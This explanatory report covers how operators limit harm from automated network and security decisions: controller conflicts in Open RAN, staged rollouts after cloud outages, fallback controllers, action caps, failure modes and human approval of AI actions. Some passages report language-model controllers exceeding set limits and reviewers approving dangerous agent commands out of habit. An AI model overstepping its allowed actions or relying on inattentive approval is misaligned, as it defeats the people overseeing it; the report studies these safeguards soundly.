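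Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, argue that ranking systems on a single scale is a poor guide to whether they deserve trust. They would assess each system on five properties: how it makes decisions, how it adapts, what it knows, how much authority it has, and how it exchanges goals and evidence with people. A system can be advanced in one property and primitive in another.

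An operator's control loops can conflict even when each has a high autonomy level. For example, an energy-saving loop and a throughput loop could both qualify for Level 4 and still undo each other's changes. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 60% of respondents called automation across different parts of the network very challenging.

### An energy saver and a throughput controller

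Suppose two neighbouring cells, A and B, can each serve 100 users. An energy-saving controller switches off any cell with fewer than 20 users. When a cell has more than 80 users, a throughput controller moves users to a neighbouring cell until 75 remain. A currently has 82 users and B has 8.

Both controllers receive these counts at the same moment. The energy saver sends a command to turn B off because B is nearly empty. The throughput controller sends commands to move seven users from A to B and to keep B on to receive them. This is a direct conflict, in which two controllers request incompatible values for the same setting. The seven users cannot move to B if it turns off first, and if they move before it turns off, it will have 15 users on it when it does.

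Software can detect a direct conflict by comparing the controllers' orders. The operator could also prevent this conflict by giving the energy saver sole control of B's power and adding a rule that it turns B on when A has more than 85 users. The throughput controller would then be allowed only to move users between cells that are already on.

The controllers no longer share a setting, but they still share a measurement, the number of users on each cell. Switching B off crowds A, which is what the throughput controller is there to prevent. This is an indirect conflict: one controller's change to its own setting worsens a measurement that another controller is responsible for. Suppose the energy saver also leaves a newly woken cell alone for one cycle. With B off and all 90 users on A, the controllers do the following:

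| Users on A | Users on B | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Off | The energy saver wakes B, because A has more than 85 users |
| 90 | 0 | The throughput controller moves 15 users to B, leaving 75 on A |
| 75 | 15 | The energy saver switches B off, because it has fewer than 20 users |
| 90 | Off | The sequence starts again |

This oscillation continues until the number of users changes. If each step takes five minutes, the controllers complete 24 rounds in a six-hour night, moving 15 users back and forth in each one. That makes 720 unnecessary moves, any of which could interrupt a call. B is also on for two-thirds of the night, so most of the energy saving is lost.

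The counts are already correct, so better measurements wouldn't help. A split of 70 users on A and 20 on B would satisfy both controllers, but neither calculates it. The oscillation is also easy to miss in testing. With these thresholds, it occurs only when the two cells have between 86 and 94 users in total, so a joint test with 80 or 100 users wouldn't reveal it.

*Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026) describes a cell-switching system with several protections against such problems. Before a cell switches off, a separate traffic-steering program moves its users to other cells. After any change, the system blocks further changes to that cell and its neighbours for a fixed period. If cells keep switching on and off while too many users lose service, a slower program makes switch-offs less likely.

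In the example, a blocking period would slow the oscillation without removing its cause. Lowering the energy saver's threshold from 20 users to 10 would end the oscillation, because B always receives at least 11 users when it wakes. An engineer can see this for two cells and two simple rules, but it would be much harder with hundreds of cells and learned models.

### Independent programs on an open radio network

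A mobile operator's radio access network is its base stations and the equipment that controls them. Its control software was traditionally closed and specific to one vendor. An open radio access network (Open RAN) has standard interfaces, so an operator can install control programs from different developers, who may never have tested them together.

These programs run on two kinds of controller. The near-real-time controller runs xApps, which make decisions on timescales from 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time controller, whose programs are called rApps, handles work that takes a second or longer, such as setting policies and managing machine-learning models.

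*ONDT* (2026) tested an rApp that used a learned model to decide which cells to switch off. On an emulated network, it saved about 35% of the energy, while throughput outages rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. That may be a good trade, but if an energy-saving program is judged only on energy, the outages don't count against it. Another program might then respond by switching the cells back on.

Overlaps are easy to find even among common xApps. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) considers four. Two adjust handovers (when a phone moves from one cell to another), one to prevent dropped connections and the other to spread the load. The third sets transmit power to balance coverage and capacity, and the fourth saves energy by switching off underused cells. The first two can make conflicting handover changes, and the last two can conflict when one raises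 a cell's transmit power and the other switches the cell off.

Conflict-detection software relies on a catalogue of which settings affect which measurements. It can use the catalogue to trace an indirect conflict from a poor measurement back to the program that caused it. But some effects are missing from the catalogue. Researchers call the resulting conflicts implicit, and the software can detect them only after performance has changed.

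Once the software detects a conflict, it mostly applies fixed rules. According to Belter and Głąbowski, it may suppress one program's action, or roll the configuration back after performance has fallen. These rules are quick enough for the near-real-time controller, and engineers can predict what they will do. But a rule that always favours coverage will block power reductions even where the signal is strong. Rollback helps only after users have had worse service, and the energy saver may soon order the same switch-off again if its own rule stays the same.

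### A measured conflict over transmit power

*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) measured the harm from one such conflict in a simulated network of 13 base stations and 117 users. A coverage xApp requested more transmit power where the signal was weak, while an energy-saving xApp requested less. All the programs made decisions every half-second.

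Their method, which they call triage, doesn't intervene in every conflict. It first predicts the weakest signal that would result if both requests went through. The researchers compared 180 earlier predictions with the actual signal and found that a margin of 3.36 decibels (dB) should cover 95% of the errors. The operator's minimum signal was −95 dBm, on a scale where numbers closer to zero are stronger. Triage then has three options:

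- If the prediction is −91.64 dBm or higher, it lets both requests through, because even an error of 3.36 dB would leave the signal at or above the minimum.
- If the prediction is below −98.36 dBm, it reduces or blocks the power cut.
- If the prediction lies between these values, it holds the power cut back and waits for the next measurement. After two such delays, it reduces or blocks the cut.

The researchers compared triage with no mitigation and with a fixed rule that always gave the coverage xApp priority. These are the averages over 20 simulation runs:

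| Policy | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Energy (joules) | Signal below minimum at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Coverage always has priority | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

Doing nothing about the conflict between controllers gave the worst results on every measure. Triage raised throughput by 17% compared with doing nothing and by 4% compared with fixed priority. In the same comparisons, energy use differed by only 2.6% and 0.7%. Even with triage, the signal was too weak at more than half of the decisions.

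Some of the results are hard to explain. Fixed priority blocked every conflicting power cut, yet the network used less energy than it did with no mitigation. The network also had a weak signal more often under fixed priority than under triage, even though triage allowed some cuts. Wadud and colleagues attribute these differences to the way triage manages each intervention, but they don't trace how it produced them. The simulation is therefore better evidence that conflict handling matters than that triage would outperform the other methods on a real network.

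The researchers also say that triage needed 30% fewer interventions. In the run they chose to illustrate this, fixed priority intervened in all 400 conflicts, while triage intervened in 280, delayed 101 and left 19 alone. But a delay also blocks the energy saver's request, at least briefly. If delays are counted as interventions, the reduction is under 5%, which the paper also reports.

Triage depends on accurate predictions. When the researchers reclassified the same conflicts with an error margin of 12 dB, the share that triage could settle without a delay fell from 88.5% to 14%. The margin is reliable only if future errors resemble earlier ones, and they might not in a dense city with less predictable signals. The experiment also covered only a direct conflict between two programs, so it doesn't show whether triage would stop an oscillation like the one between cells A and B.

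### Decisions that carry their assumptions

Later changes to the network can make an approved action unsafe, so Belter and Głąbowski propose that every decision should include the action, the assumptions that make it acceptable, and the resources and other controllers it depends on. A separate software layer would check the assumptions before execution and again whenever something relevant changed.

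In one example, traffic is low and an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of a cell's frequency bands. The decision assumes that traffic will stay below a threshold, that the remaining capacity will be enough and that no other controller needs the carrier. It passes the checking layer's first check. Then a capacity controller predicts a rise in traffic, so the same decision fails the next check, although the energy controller's model made no mistake. The checking layer reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off.

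The layer could also delay or reject an action, or reverse one that has already taken effect. It would choose between two controllers based on how critical each service is, the operator's policy, how urgent each decision is and whether the action is easy to undo.

This could stop the oscillation between cells A and B. Suppose each order to switch B off included the assumption that A would then have no more than 85 users. With 75 users on A and 15 on B, switching B off would leave A with 90, so the layer would reject the order and B would stay on.

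However, someone has to supply that assumption. If a learned model can't output its own assumptions, Belter and Głąbowski suggest recording the network conditions at the time of the decision and checking that they still hold. That check would not stop the oscillation, because B still has 15 users when the order arrives. Explicit limits from the operator would work better, but the operator would have to know which limits matter, and implicit conflicts arise from relationships that nobody has listed.

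The decision, the check and the enforcement must also fit within one cycle of the control loop. If a loop has 100 milliseconds and spends 60 on the decision and 30 on enforcement, only 10 remain for the check. The number of pairs of loops that could interact grows from 190 with 20 loops to 4,950 with 100. Belter and Głąbowski propose mapping the dependencies so that the layer can skip unrelated pairs, and doing the slower analysis in the background.

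Their work is a proposal with an initial formal model, and they leave experimental evaluation to future research. Nobody yet knows how many harmful decisions the layer would catch, how many harmless ones it would block, or whether it would be fast enough for the near-real-time controller.

Zhang and colleagues put more emphasis on which software has the authority to change the network. They would separate the software that proposes a change from the software that carries it out, and let a system execute only what it can verify and has permission to do. A language model could then draft a change, but established controllers and verification tools would control whether it reached the network. This would help against a bad proposal from one model, but it would help against conflicts only if the verification covered the combined effect of several changes, because each step in the oscillation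 between A and B looks reasonable when checked alone.

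## How can the damage from a wrong decision be limited?

An operator can limit how many people a mistake reaches, how long it lasts and how hard it is to reverse. Some safeguards apply before a new model or data file reaches the network, and others apply when the model decides or when the system carries out the action. Operators also have to choose what happens to traffic if the decision system breaks.

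### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a small share of machines or users, check that nothing has gone wrong, and then extend it. Cloudflare released software this way before its outages of November and December 2025. A new program went first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with free users, and the system could reverse a bad release automatically. But Cloudflare admits that configuration changes, such as the bot-detection feature file, skipped these stages. A new security rule, for instance, reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

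The December outage came from the same gap. Cloudflare (2025) was increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in the web framework React. Engineers rolled out that change gradually, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a configuration system that couldn't release changes gradually. This triggered an old bug, and sites that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

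The engineers had used a kill switch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. They followed the standard procedure, but had previously used the switch only on other types of rule. A kill switch has to take effect everywhere at once to be useful, so a bug in one is especially damaging. Operators therefore need to test it on every type of rule beforehand.

Cloudflare made the repairs its top priority and announced in May 2026 that it had finished them. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes a new internal system, Snapstone, that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and rolls the changes back if something goes wrong. The company's own configuration changes now go out in stages by default "in most cases". Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers. Updates to the service that runs customers' own code reach free customers first, so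 a faulty update should affect only a small share of them before the system reverses it.

Cloudflare says this work would have avoided both outages. That is plausible, because the faults appeared as soon as the changes arrived, but it is the company's own judgement. Other automated changes can also go wrong. Cloudflare reports that on 22 January 2026, while the programme was under way, an error in an automated routing policy caused a router in Miami to announce routes that should have stayed private.

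A staged rollout catches only faults that appear during the rollout. In 2025, Google released new code for checking requests against policy one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the code lacked proper error handling and later caused an outage.

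A small loss of accuracy is also hard to catch in a short first stage. Suppose a new model doubles the false positive rate on the example network of 10 million flows a day, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. An hour-long first stage on 1% of traffic would cover about 4,200 flows, and engineers would expect 0.4 wrong blocks from the old model and 0.8 from the new one, too small a difference to tell them apart. A short stage works well for finding crashes and mass blocks, but engineers need shadow mode or a much longer stage to detect a modest rise in wrong blocks.

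Releasing updates in stages also delays useful ones. If a staged release of Cloudflare's feature file takes 20 minutes, the last machines always run on data at least that old, which gives new bots a little more time before those machines can detect them. That delay seems worth accepting to avoid a worldwide outage.

### Checking files from inside the company

After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users. Counting the features in the faulty file or looking for duplicate rows would have exposed the error before any server loaded the file.

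The company also wrote engineering rules that require every service to confirm that the systems it depends on are in an expected state. AI code reviewers flag changes that may break these rules, and a person must then review those changes.

These checks find malformed data but can miss false data that is correctly formatted. The alerts that locked users out of Microsoft accounts in April 2025 looked like any other leaked-credentials alerts, except that their number was unusual. A useful check would therefore also compare the day's alert volume with that of a normal day.

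### Rules that a model cannot override

An operator can also write fixed rules that take precedence over the model's decisions. In *Safeguard*, Lyu, Yu and Catudal (2026) tested this on a small software-defined network in a research facility. Two machines flooded a server with traffic while a third made normal connections to it. Detection software examined the traffic and had the network's controller block any source address that looked malicious.

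The researchers made the detection rules far too strict on purpose. The software blocked a machine if it:

- sent a rapid series of connection requests;
- contacted more than three ports within the tracking period;
- contacted more than two addresses within that period.

They then added one safeguard rule that exempted any machine that connected to a specific, known-good port on the server. Without this rule, the software blocked a legitimate machine that it left alone when the rule was in place.

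Lyu and colleagues had planned to use a machine-learning model in their experiment, but they couldn't reproduce one published design or get another to work, so they instead built over-strict rules to imitate a model's false positives. They replayed recorded traffic, showed the result for one legitimate machine, and did not measure error rates or delay. The experiment shows that an exemption can prevent a wrong block, which follows almost directly from how they defined an exemption. It doesn't show how many wrong blocks exemptions would prevent on a real network, or how many attacks they would let through.

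The rule would also be easy to abuse, because an attacker who made one connection to the known-good port would escape all further checks. Lyu and colleagues suggest using certificates instead, which would deny outsiders the exemption but still exempt a legitimate laptop that an attacker had taken over. It would be safer to exempt only the known-good connection and keep checking the machine's other traffic.

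Fixed rules can also require more evidence. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security teams that can't deliver a verdict until it has evidence from at least two distinct sources. Until then, the software removes the verdict from the agent's available actions, so the agent can't bypass the requirement.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design keeps a second controller ready to take over if the first one makes the system unsafe. Engineers originally developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a learned model, normally runs the system but is not guaranteed to be safe. A simple, trusted controller can bring the system to a safe state. A third component monitors the system and its surroundings and switches between the two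 controllers.

Nobody can fully verify the learned model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the design therefore aims to limit the model's authority, so that the model acts only while the assumptions behind its safe use hold.

For a company's logins, the trusted controller might be a short list of written rules that require a valid password, a second login factor and a known device. Suppose the learned model normally denies 1% of logins from known devices, and the monitor hands control to the rules if the model denies more than 10 of the last 200. If a faulty update made the model deny everyone, the rules would take over after about ten wrong denials. The monitor should also check that scores are valid, which would have caught the scores of zero from Cloudflare's old proxy in November 2025.

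A safe range is harder to define for a network than for a vehicle. A vehicle can often slow down or stop, but blocking everything and allowing everything are both dangerous on a network. A jump in denials may also mean that the model is correctly blocking an attack. The login monitor therefore counts only known devices, but an attacker with many stolen laptops could still trigger the switch and face weaker defences.

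*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes how to find some of the limits from data. Its system, REGUARD, runs a learned controller on normal traffic and records the usual range of each measurement. It then learns rules of the form "if these measurements are unusually high or low, adjust the decision this way". Engineers can read the rules, which correct the model's decisions without replacing the model.

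Designers also have to decide when the learned model gets control back. In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that retrains the learned controller in the meantime and lets it take control again. On a network, a quick return could cause the two controllers to alternate, like the cells in the previous section that kept switching on and off, so the monitor should wait for a period of normal readings before returning control. Belter and Głąbowski add that telecom networks complicate the design because many controllers in different parts of the network depend on one another. Replacing one with its simple version can disrupt the others.

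### Limits on the action

If a wrong decision gets past these safeguards, the damage depends on the action it triggers. In Microsoft Defender, for example, an operator can limit the scope and duration of that action, and reverse it.

The first way to limit damage is to use the smallest action that will stop the attack. For a compromised account, this can mean restricting the account on protected devices instead of disabling it, which Microsoft says preserves normal work where possible. Isolating a device is more drastic, but customers can choose services that keep working on it. Microsoft says its isolation feature currently covers only workstations, so it can't isolate a company's main database server by mistake.

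An expiry time on a block limits the damage even if nobody notices the mistake. Defender's isolation of a device lifts automatically after a set period, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports. But if the device is compromised and nobody has cleaned it, the attacker may resume the attack when the isolation ends. Microsoft warns of the same risk when someone manually releases a device too early. An operator could have the system check for remaining signs of attack before it lifts a block, though a model that was wrong the first time may well repeat its mistake.

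Operators can also exempt chosen assets from automatic actions. Defender lets administrators exclude device groups, individual accounts and IP addresses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exclusions because they weaken protection against serious attacks. Excluding a device group also affects Defender's automated investigation and its other responses for that group.

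Microsoft's advice is reasonable for most laptops. It is less convincing for a machine that a hospital needs to treat patients, where a wrong block could be worse than a short delay in stopping an intruder. However, attackers often target the machines that people most want to exclude from automatic protection. An operator could instead keep those machines protected but allow only mild automatic actions, such as cutting one suspicious connection, and have staff on call for anything stronger.

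Staff can undo a Defender containment from the incident page by selecting the device or account and releasing it. A status column shows which restrictions are still active. SENTINEL-RL logs the network state, action, time and model version for every decision. Staff who discover a faulty version can use such a log to release everything that version blocked and leave the other blocks in place. They can also replace the model by changing a single setting.

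Reversing an automated action can go wrong in two ways. Another program may reverse an action that was correct. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly enables every current employee's account, including one that Defender has just disabled to stop an attacker. A block may also lock out the people who need to reverse it. During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own access controls kept engineers from some of the tools they needed. The company has since built backup login routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026.

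### Capping the number of actions

A cap limits how many actions a system can take in a given time. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, decided to add one after an outage in October 2025, when software removed healthy equipment from service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that health checks tested new servers before those servers had received their network settings. The checks repeatedly failed and then passed, and the extra work slowed the checking system. As a result, the software moved traffic away from whole data-centre zones, which left some customers without enough capacity. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. and turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. AWS is now limiting how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, can remove in this way.

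That case involved no learned model, but *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested fixed limits on language models that controlled a load balancer. The models could change each server's share of the traffic or "drain" a server, which takes it out of use. The limits allowed only one drain per cycle and restricted how much a share could change in one step.

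The models exceeded a limit in 1.63% of all decision steps. In 62 steps, a model tried to drain two or three servers at once. The smallest model in one family exceeded a limit in 5.2% of its steps. The best large models never did, so the limits did not restrict them in this test, but they stopped weaker models from draining several servers at once.

Suppose a faulty model flags 5,000 healthy devices at a steady rate between 09:00 and 09:10, and the system isolates each one immediately. Staff find the fault at 13:00 and release every device. With no limits, the average device is offline for 3 hours and 55 minutes.

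Now suppose the system may isolate only 20 devices at the start of each hour, and the other flagged devices wait in a queue. It isolates one group of 20 at each of 09:00, 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00. These groups are offline for four, three, two and one hours, so the total is 20 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 200 device-hours. If each isolation also expires after one hour, each group is offline for only that hour.

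| Limits | Devices isolated | Device-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 19,583 |
| One-hour expiry only | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cap of 20 an hour | 80 | 200 |
| Cap and one-hour expiry | 80 | 80 |

The cap accounts for most of the saving. The expiry helps more when staff respond slowly. If the fault began in the evening and nobody fixed it for 12 hours, the total would be 59,583 device-hours with no limits, 1,560 with the cap and 240 with both. The expiry-only row assumes that the model flags each device once. If it kept flagging the same devices, the system would isolate them again as soon as they were released, so without a cap the expiry would save almost nothing.

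The same cap can be disastrous in a real outbreak. Suppose malware has infected 100 devices by 09:00, the model correctly flags all of them, and each infected device that stays online infects one more every hour. Without a cap, the system isolates all 100 within minutes and the outbreak ends. With the cap, it isolates 20 and leaves 80 online, which become 160 by 10:00. If x devices are infected and online at the start of one hour, the number at the start of the next is:

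2 × (x − 20)

The cap can hold an outbreak of 40 devices steady, because isolating 20 leaves 20 that double back to 40, but a larger outbreak keeps growing. Starting from 100, the number of infected devices online grows to 160, 280, 520 and then 1,000 by 13:00. Another 80 are in isolation, so the malware has reached 1,080 devices instead of 100. With the one-hour expiry, devices return to the network still infected, and the total is 1,300.

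In these examples, the cap prevents about 19,400 device-hours offline when the model is faulty and allows 980 extra infections when it is right. If the two events were equally likely, the cap would be worthwhile only if each extra infection did less harm than about 20 device-hours offline. Having to rebuild a laptop might do about that much harm, but stolen data could do far more.

An operator can ease this trade-off. When the system reaches the cap, it can immediately alert someone who can raise it, and meanwhile take milder steps against the devices in the queue. Blocking file sharing between workstations, for instance, might slow the malware without taking thousands of healthy laptops offline. The operator could also set a higher cap for when several independent sources agree that an attack is spreading.

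### When the decision system breaks

If no valid decision arrives, the enforcement point can fail open and let all traffic through, fail closed and block all traffic, or fail stale and keep using the last good configuration.

Cloudflare now fails stale where possible, meaning that a server that can't read a new feature file should continue with the old one. If there is no usable old file, the bot-detection system should fail open and let traffic through, because customers would rather receive some unwanted bots than lose their sites. For other services, Cloudflare chooses between failing open and failing closed by asking whether reduced service is better than none. It said in December 2025 that some services would probably let customers choose. After its 2025 outage, Google also promised to make its policy-check service fail open. *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025) calls this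 wise for a service whose failure can stop everything else.

Cloudflare's test gives different answers for different systems:

| System | Fail open | Fail closed | Fail stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | Bots get in along with customers | Nobody can use the site | The newest bots may get in |
| Hospital records | Anyone on the network may read private records | A doctor may not see a patient's allergies | A person dismissed today keeps access, and a new doctor has none |
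| Payment network | Fraudulent payments go through | Shops can't take payments | Older kinds of fraud are still caught, but newer ones may get through |

For the website, the sensible order is to keep the last working policy in force (fail stale), then allow all traffic (fail open) if that isn't possible. Failing stale is also the best first choice for the hospital, because most staff need the same access they had yesterday. Failing open would expose records, and that exposure could not be undone. If the hospital had to block all traffic (fail closed), doctors would need an emergency route, with each use logged so that staff could check it later.

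The choice is less clear for the payment network. Suppose it handles a million payments an hour, and its fraud model normally stops 1,000 fraudulent ones averaging $100. Failing open would cost $100,000 an hour, while failing closed would refuse 999,000 legitimate payments. Failing open is cheaper if each refusal costs more than about 10 cents. But if criminals noticed and sent 20,000 fraudulent payments an hour, the loss would be $2 million, and the break-even point would rise to about $2 a refusal. The network could let small payments through and hold large ones, which would limit the fraud and let most shops keep taking payments.

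Failing stale, which means continuing to use the last saved permissions, becomes riskier with time. The list is nearly right after an hour, but after a month it still gives access to everybody who has left since it was saved. The operator should set a maximum age, after which the system switches to its open or closed setting.

A fallback works only if the system detects that something has failed. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking service if that service didn't respond successfully. During the October 2025 outage, the service responded with invalid data, so the bypass never started and the site blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours. An enforcement point therefore has to check both that a response arrived and that its contents make sense.

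## What does a human approval step add, and when is one required?

Most of the safeguards in the previous section limit the damage from a wrong decision. An approval step can prevent that damage if the reviewer recognises the mistake and answers in time.

### Knowledge that isn't in the logs

A reviewer may know things about an organisation that nobody has recorded. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much such knowledge matters at a large university's security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts. They built a language-model agent that looked up the facts behind an alert, drafted a report and recommended a response. The agent could read the centre's systems but not change them, so an analyst always made the decision.

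Six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They reused at least some of its text in 98 of their reports. But in 34 reports, they deleted the action it proposed and recommended doing nothing.

The agent had called 40 of the alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule that detects a Cloudflare tunnel, which connects a device to the outside world through Cloudflare's network. Students at this university run their own devices, and the analysts knew that tunnels were ordinary there, though an unexpected one would look suspicious at many companies. An agent that isolated devices on this evidence would have cut off students who had done nothing wrong.

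Once analysts notice a pattern in one type of alert, someone can add it to the agent's instructions, and the agent may no longer need a person to review those alerts. A reviewer is still useful for facts nobody has written down yet, such as a migration planned for tonight.

The study doesn't show how often the analysts were right, because nobody independently checked their decisions. In seven cases the agent called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues found that the agent was clearly wrong in one of these cases and considered the other six judgement calls. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent.

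### Requests that nobody answers

An approval step delays every correct block as well as every wrong one. Darktrace's *Phantom Footprints* (2026) describes a December 2025 case at a customer in the education sector. Darktrace's product can block traffic by itself, but this customer had set it to "Human Confirmation Mode", in which staff must apply each action.

On 4 December, a device contacted a suspicious server and downloaded a malicious program less than two minutes later. The system recommended blocking the connection, but nobody applied the block. Two days later, the device downloaded more malicious files and began contacting other unfamiliar servers. The system recommended stronger restrictions, which also did not take effect because they needed manual approval.

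Darktrace says full automation would have cut the malware off from its server. That is plausible, but the company chose a case that favours its product, and it doesn't explain why the staff didn't act. The second set of downloads came on a Saturday, so perhaps nobody was at work. An operator who requires approval needs to decide what the system should do when nobody answers a request. It could, for example, call someone on duty or apply a mild temporary restriction after ten minutes.

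Approval requests are more likely to go unanswered when there are many alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 security alerts a day, that two-thirds of security teams can't keep pace, and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alerts. If 5% of 3,000 alerts led to a proposed block and each took five minutes to review, the reviews would take 12.5 hours a day.

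### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment, Microsoft's randomised trial of its own product, an agent that classifies suspicious emails reported by employees. The trial recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company, and each judged 25 real emails with screenshots and other evidence. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and a control group of 52 saw neither. A third group received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an agent was involved.

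The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and substituting a plausible explanation. Each analyst's queue included one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless. The table shows how often analysts' judgement matched the agent's verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
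| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the verdict caught only 46% of the false alarms. The control group did about as badly, so the emails may have been hard to judge. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. However, there were so few judgements that seeing a mistaken verdict could have made analysts anywhere from about 13 percentage points less likely to agree with it to 25 points more likely.

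The agent's verdict had a much clearer effect on missed attacks. When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict also called it harmless, compared with 17% of the control group.

At these rates, an approval step would stop some correct blocks as well as wrong ones. Suppose the agent flags 100 emails and is right about 80 of them, the precision that Bono simulated. Analysts would approve about 70 of the 80 correct blocks and 11 of the 20 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 80% to 87%, with 9 fewer wrong blocks, but about 10 attacks would stay in people's mailboxes. By the rule given earlier, the approval step is worthwhile only if a wrong block does at least as much harm as a missed attack.

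As the model becomes more precise, reviewers refuse more correct blocks for each wrong one they prevent. At 99% precision, the same reviewers would refuse about 24 correct blocks for every 200 proposed and prevent only one wrong one. But reviewers with local knowledge might do much better. Bono's analysts were outsiders judging Microsoft employees' email, so they lacked the knowledge that helped the university's staff.

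### Approval by habit

In Bono's trial, analysts had only 25 decisions to make, and approval may become less careful over hundreds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor, used a coding agent that asks permission before it runs commands. One permission prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

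Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was announcing that this check would replace manual approval by default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them. A network engineer might be more careful with a firewall that colleagues depend on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

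In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may examine plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Still, one request to approve a containment plan may get more attention than 40 requests to block individual addresses.

Research on other tasks also suggests that habit and effort affect how people review AI output. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that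 failures of user review contributed to 105, mostly because users had turned on automatic approval to avoid the prompts.

People can also be too sceptical of AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A security reviewer who rejected correct advice to block an attack would let it continue.

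Reviewers seem to approve fewer unsafe actions when they have better evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an experiment on approving agents' actions, most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant history. A summary of the action's likely consequence was associated with a further drop, though its size was very uncertain. Reviewers who saw the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, and nobody has tested whether they would notice a wrong summary.

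The university's analysts wanted evidence they could check quickly. They were reluctant to rely on the agent's text because the language model could invent sentences. That changed when Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted, which the model couldn't produce.

An operator can test its own reviewers instead of relying on these studies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload. The operator would then know whether the approval step was preventing wrong blocks or only delaying correct ones.

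### Practitioners who disagree

People who want defensive AI to act without human approval mostly cite the speed of attacks. Aubley, chief executive of the security company Sevii, says in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) that it is time to take AI "off the leash". Craig Opie, co-founder and chief technology officer of Holocron Security, argues in BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026) that defences that wait for human decisions can't keep up with automated attacks.

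Others want autonomy with conditions. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* proposes four conditions: the system must take into account the asset and what depends on it, its actions must be narrow at first, staff must be able to reverse those actions quickly, and the system must explain each action. The article calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability". EM360Tech attributes the "assume autonomy" idea to Rik Ferguson, vice president of security intelligence at Forescout, which sells network security products.

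Howie Koh, another Forescout vice president, is more cautious. In *Why security leaders are cautious about agentic AI*, Koh wants AI to speed up investigations but says that "final decisions must remain with people", and doubts that most current systems can work reliably without expert instruction. In ITPro's *Agentic AI carries huge implications for security teams*, Inesa Dagyte, head of information security at the data-collection company Oxylabs, calls leaving an agent unattended "technically reckless".

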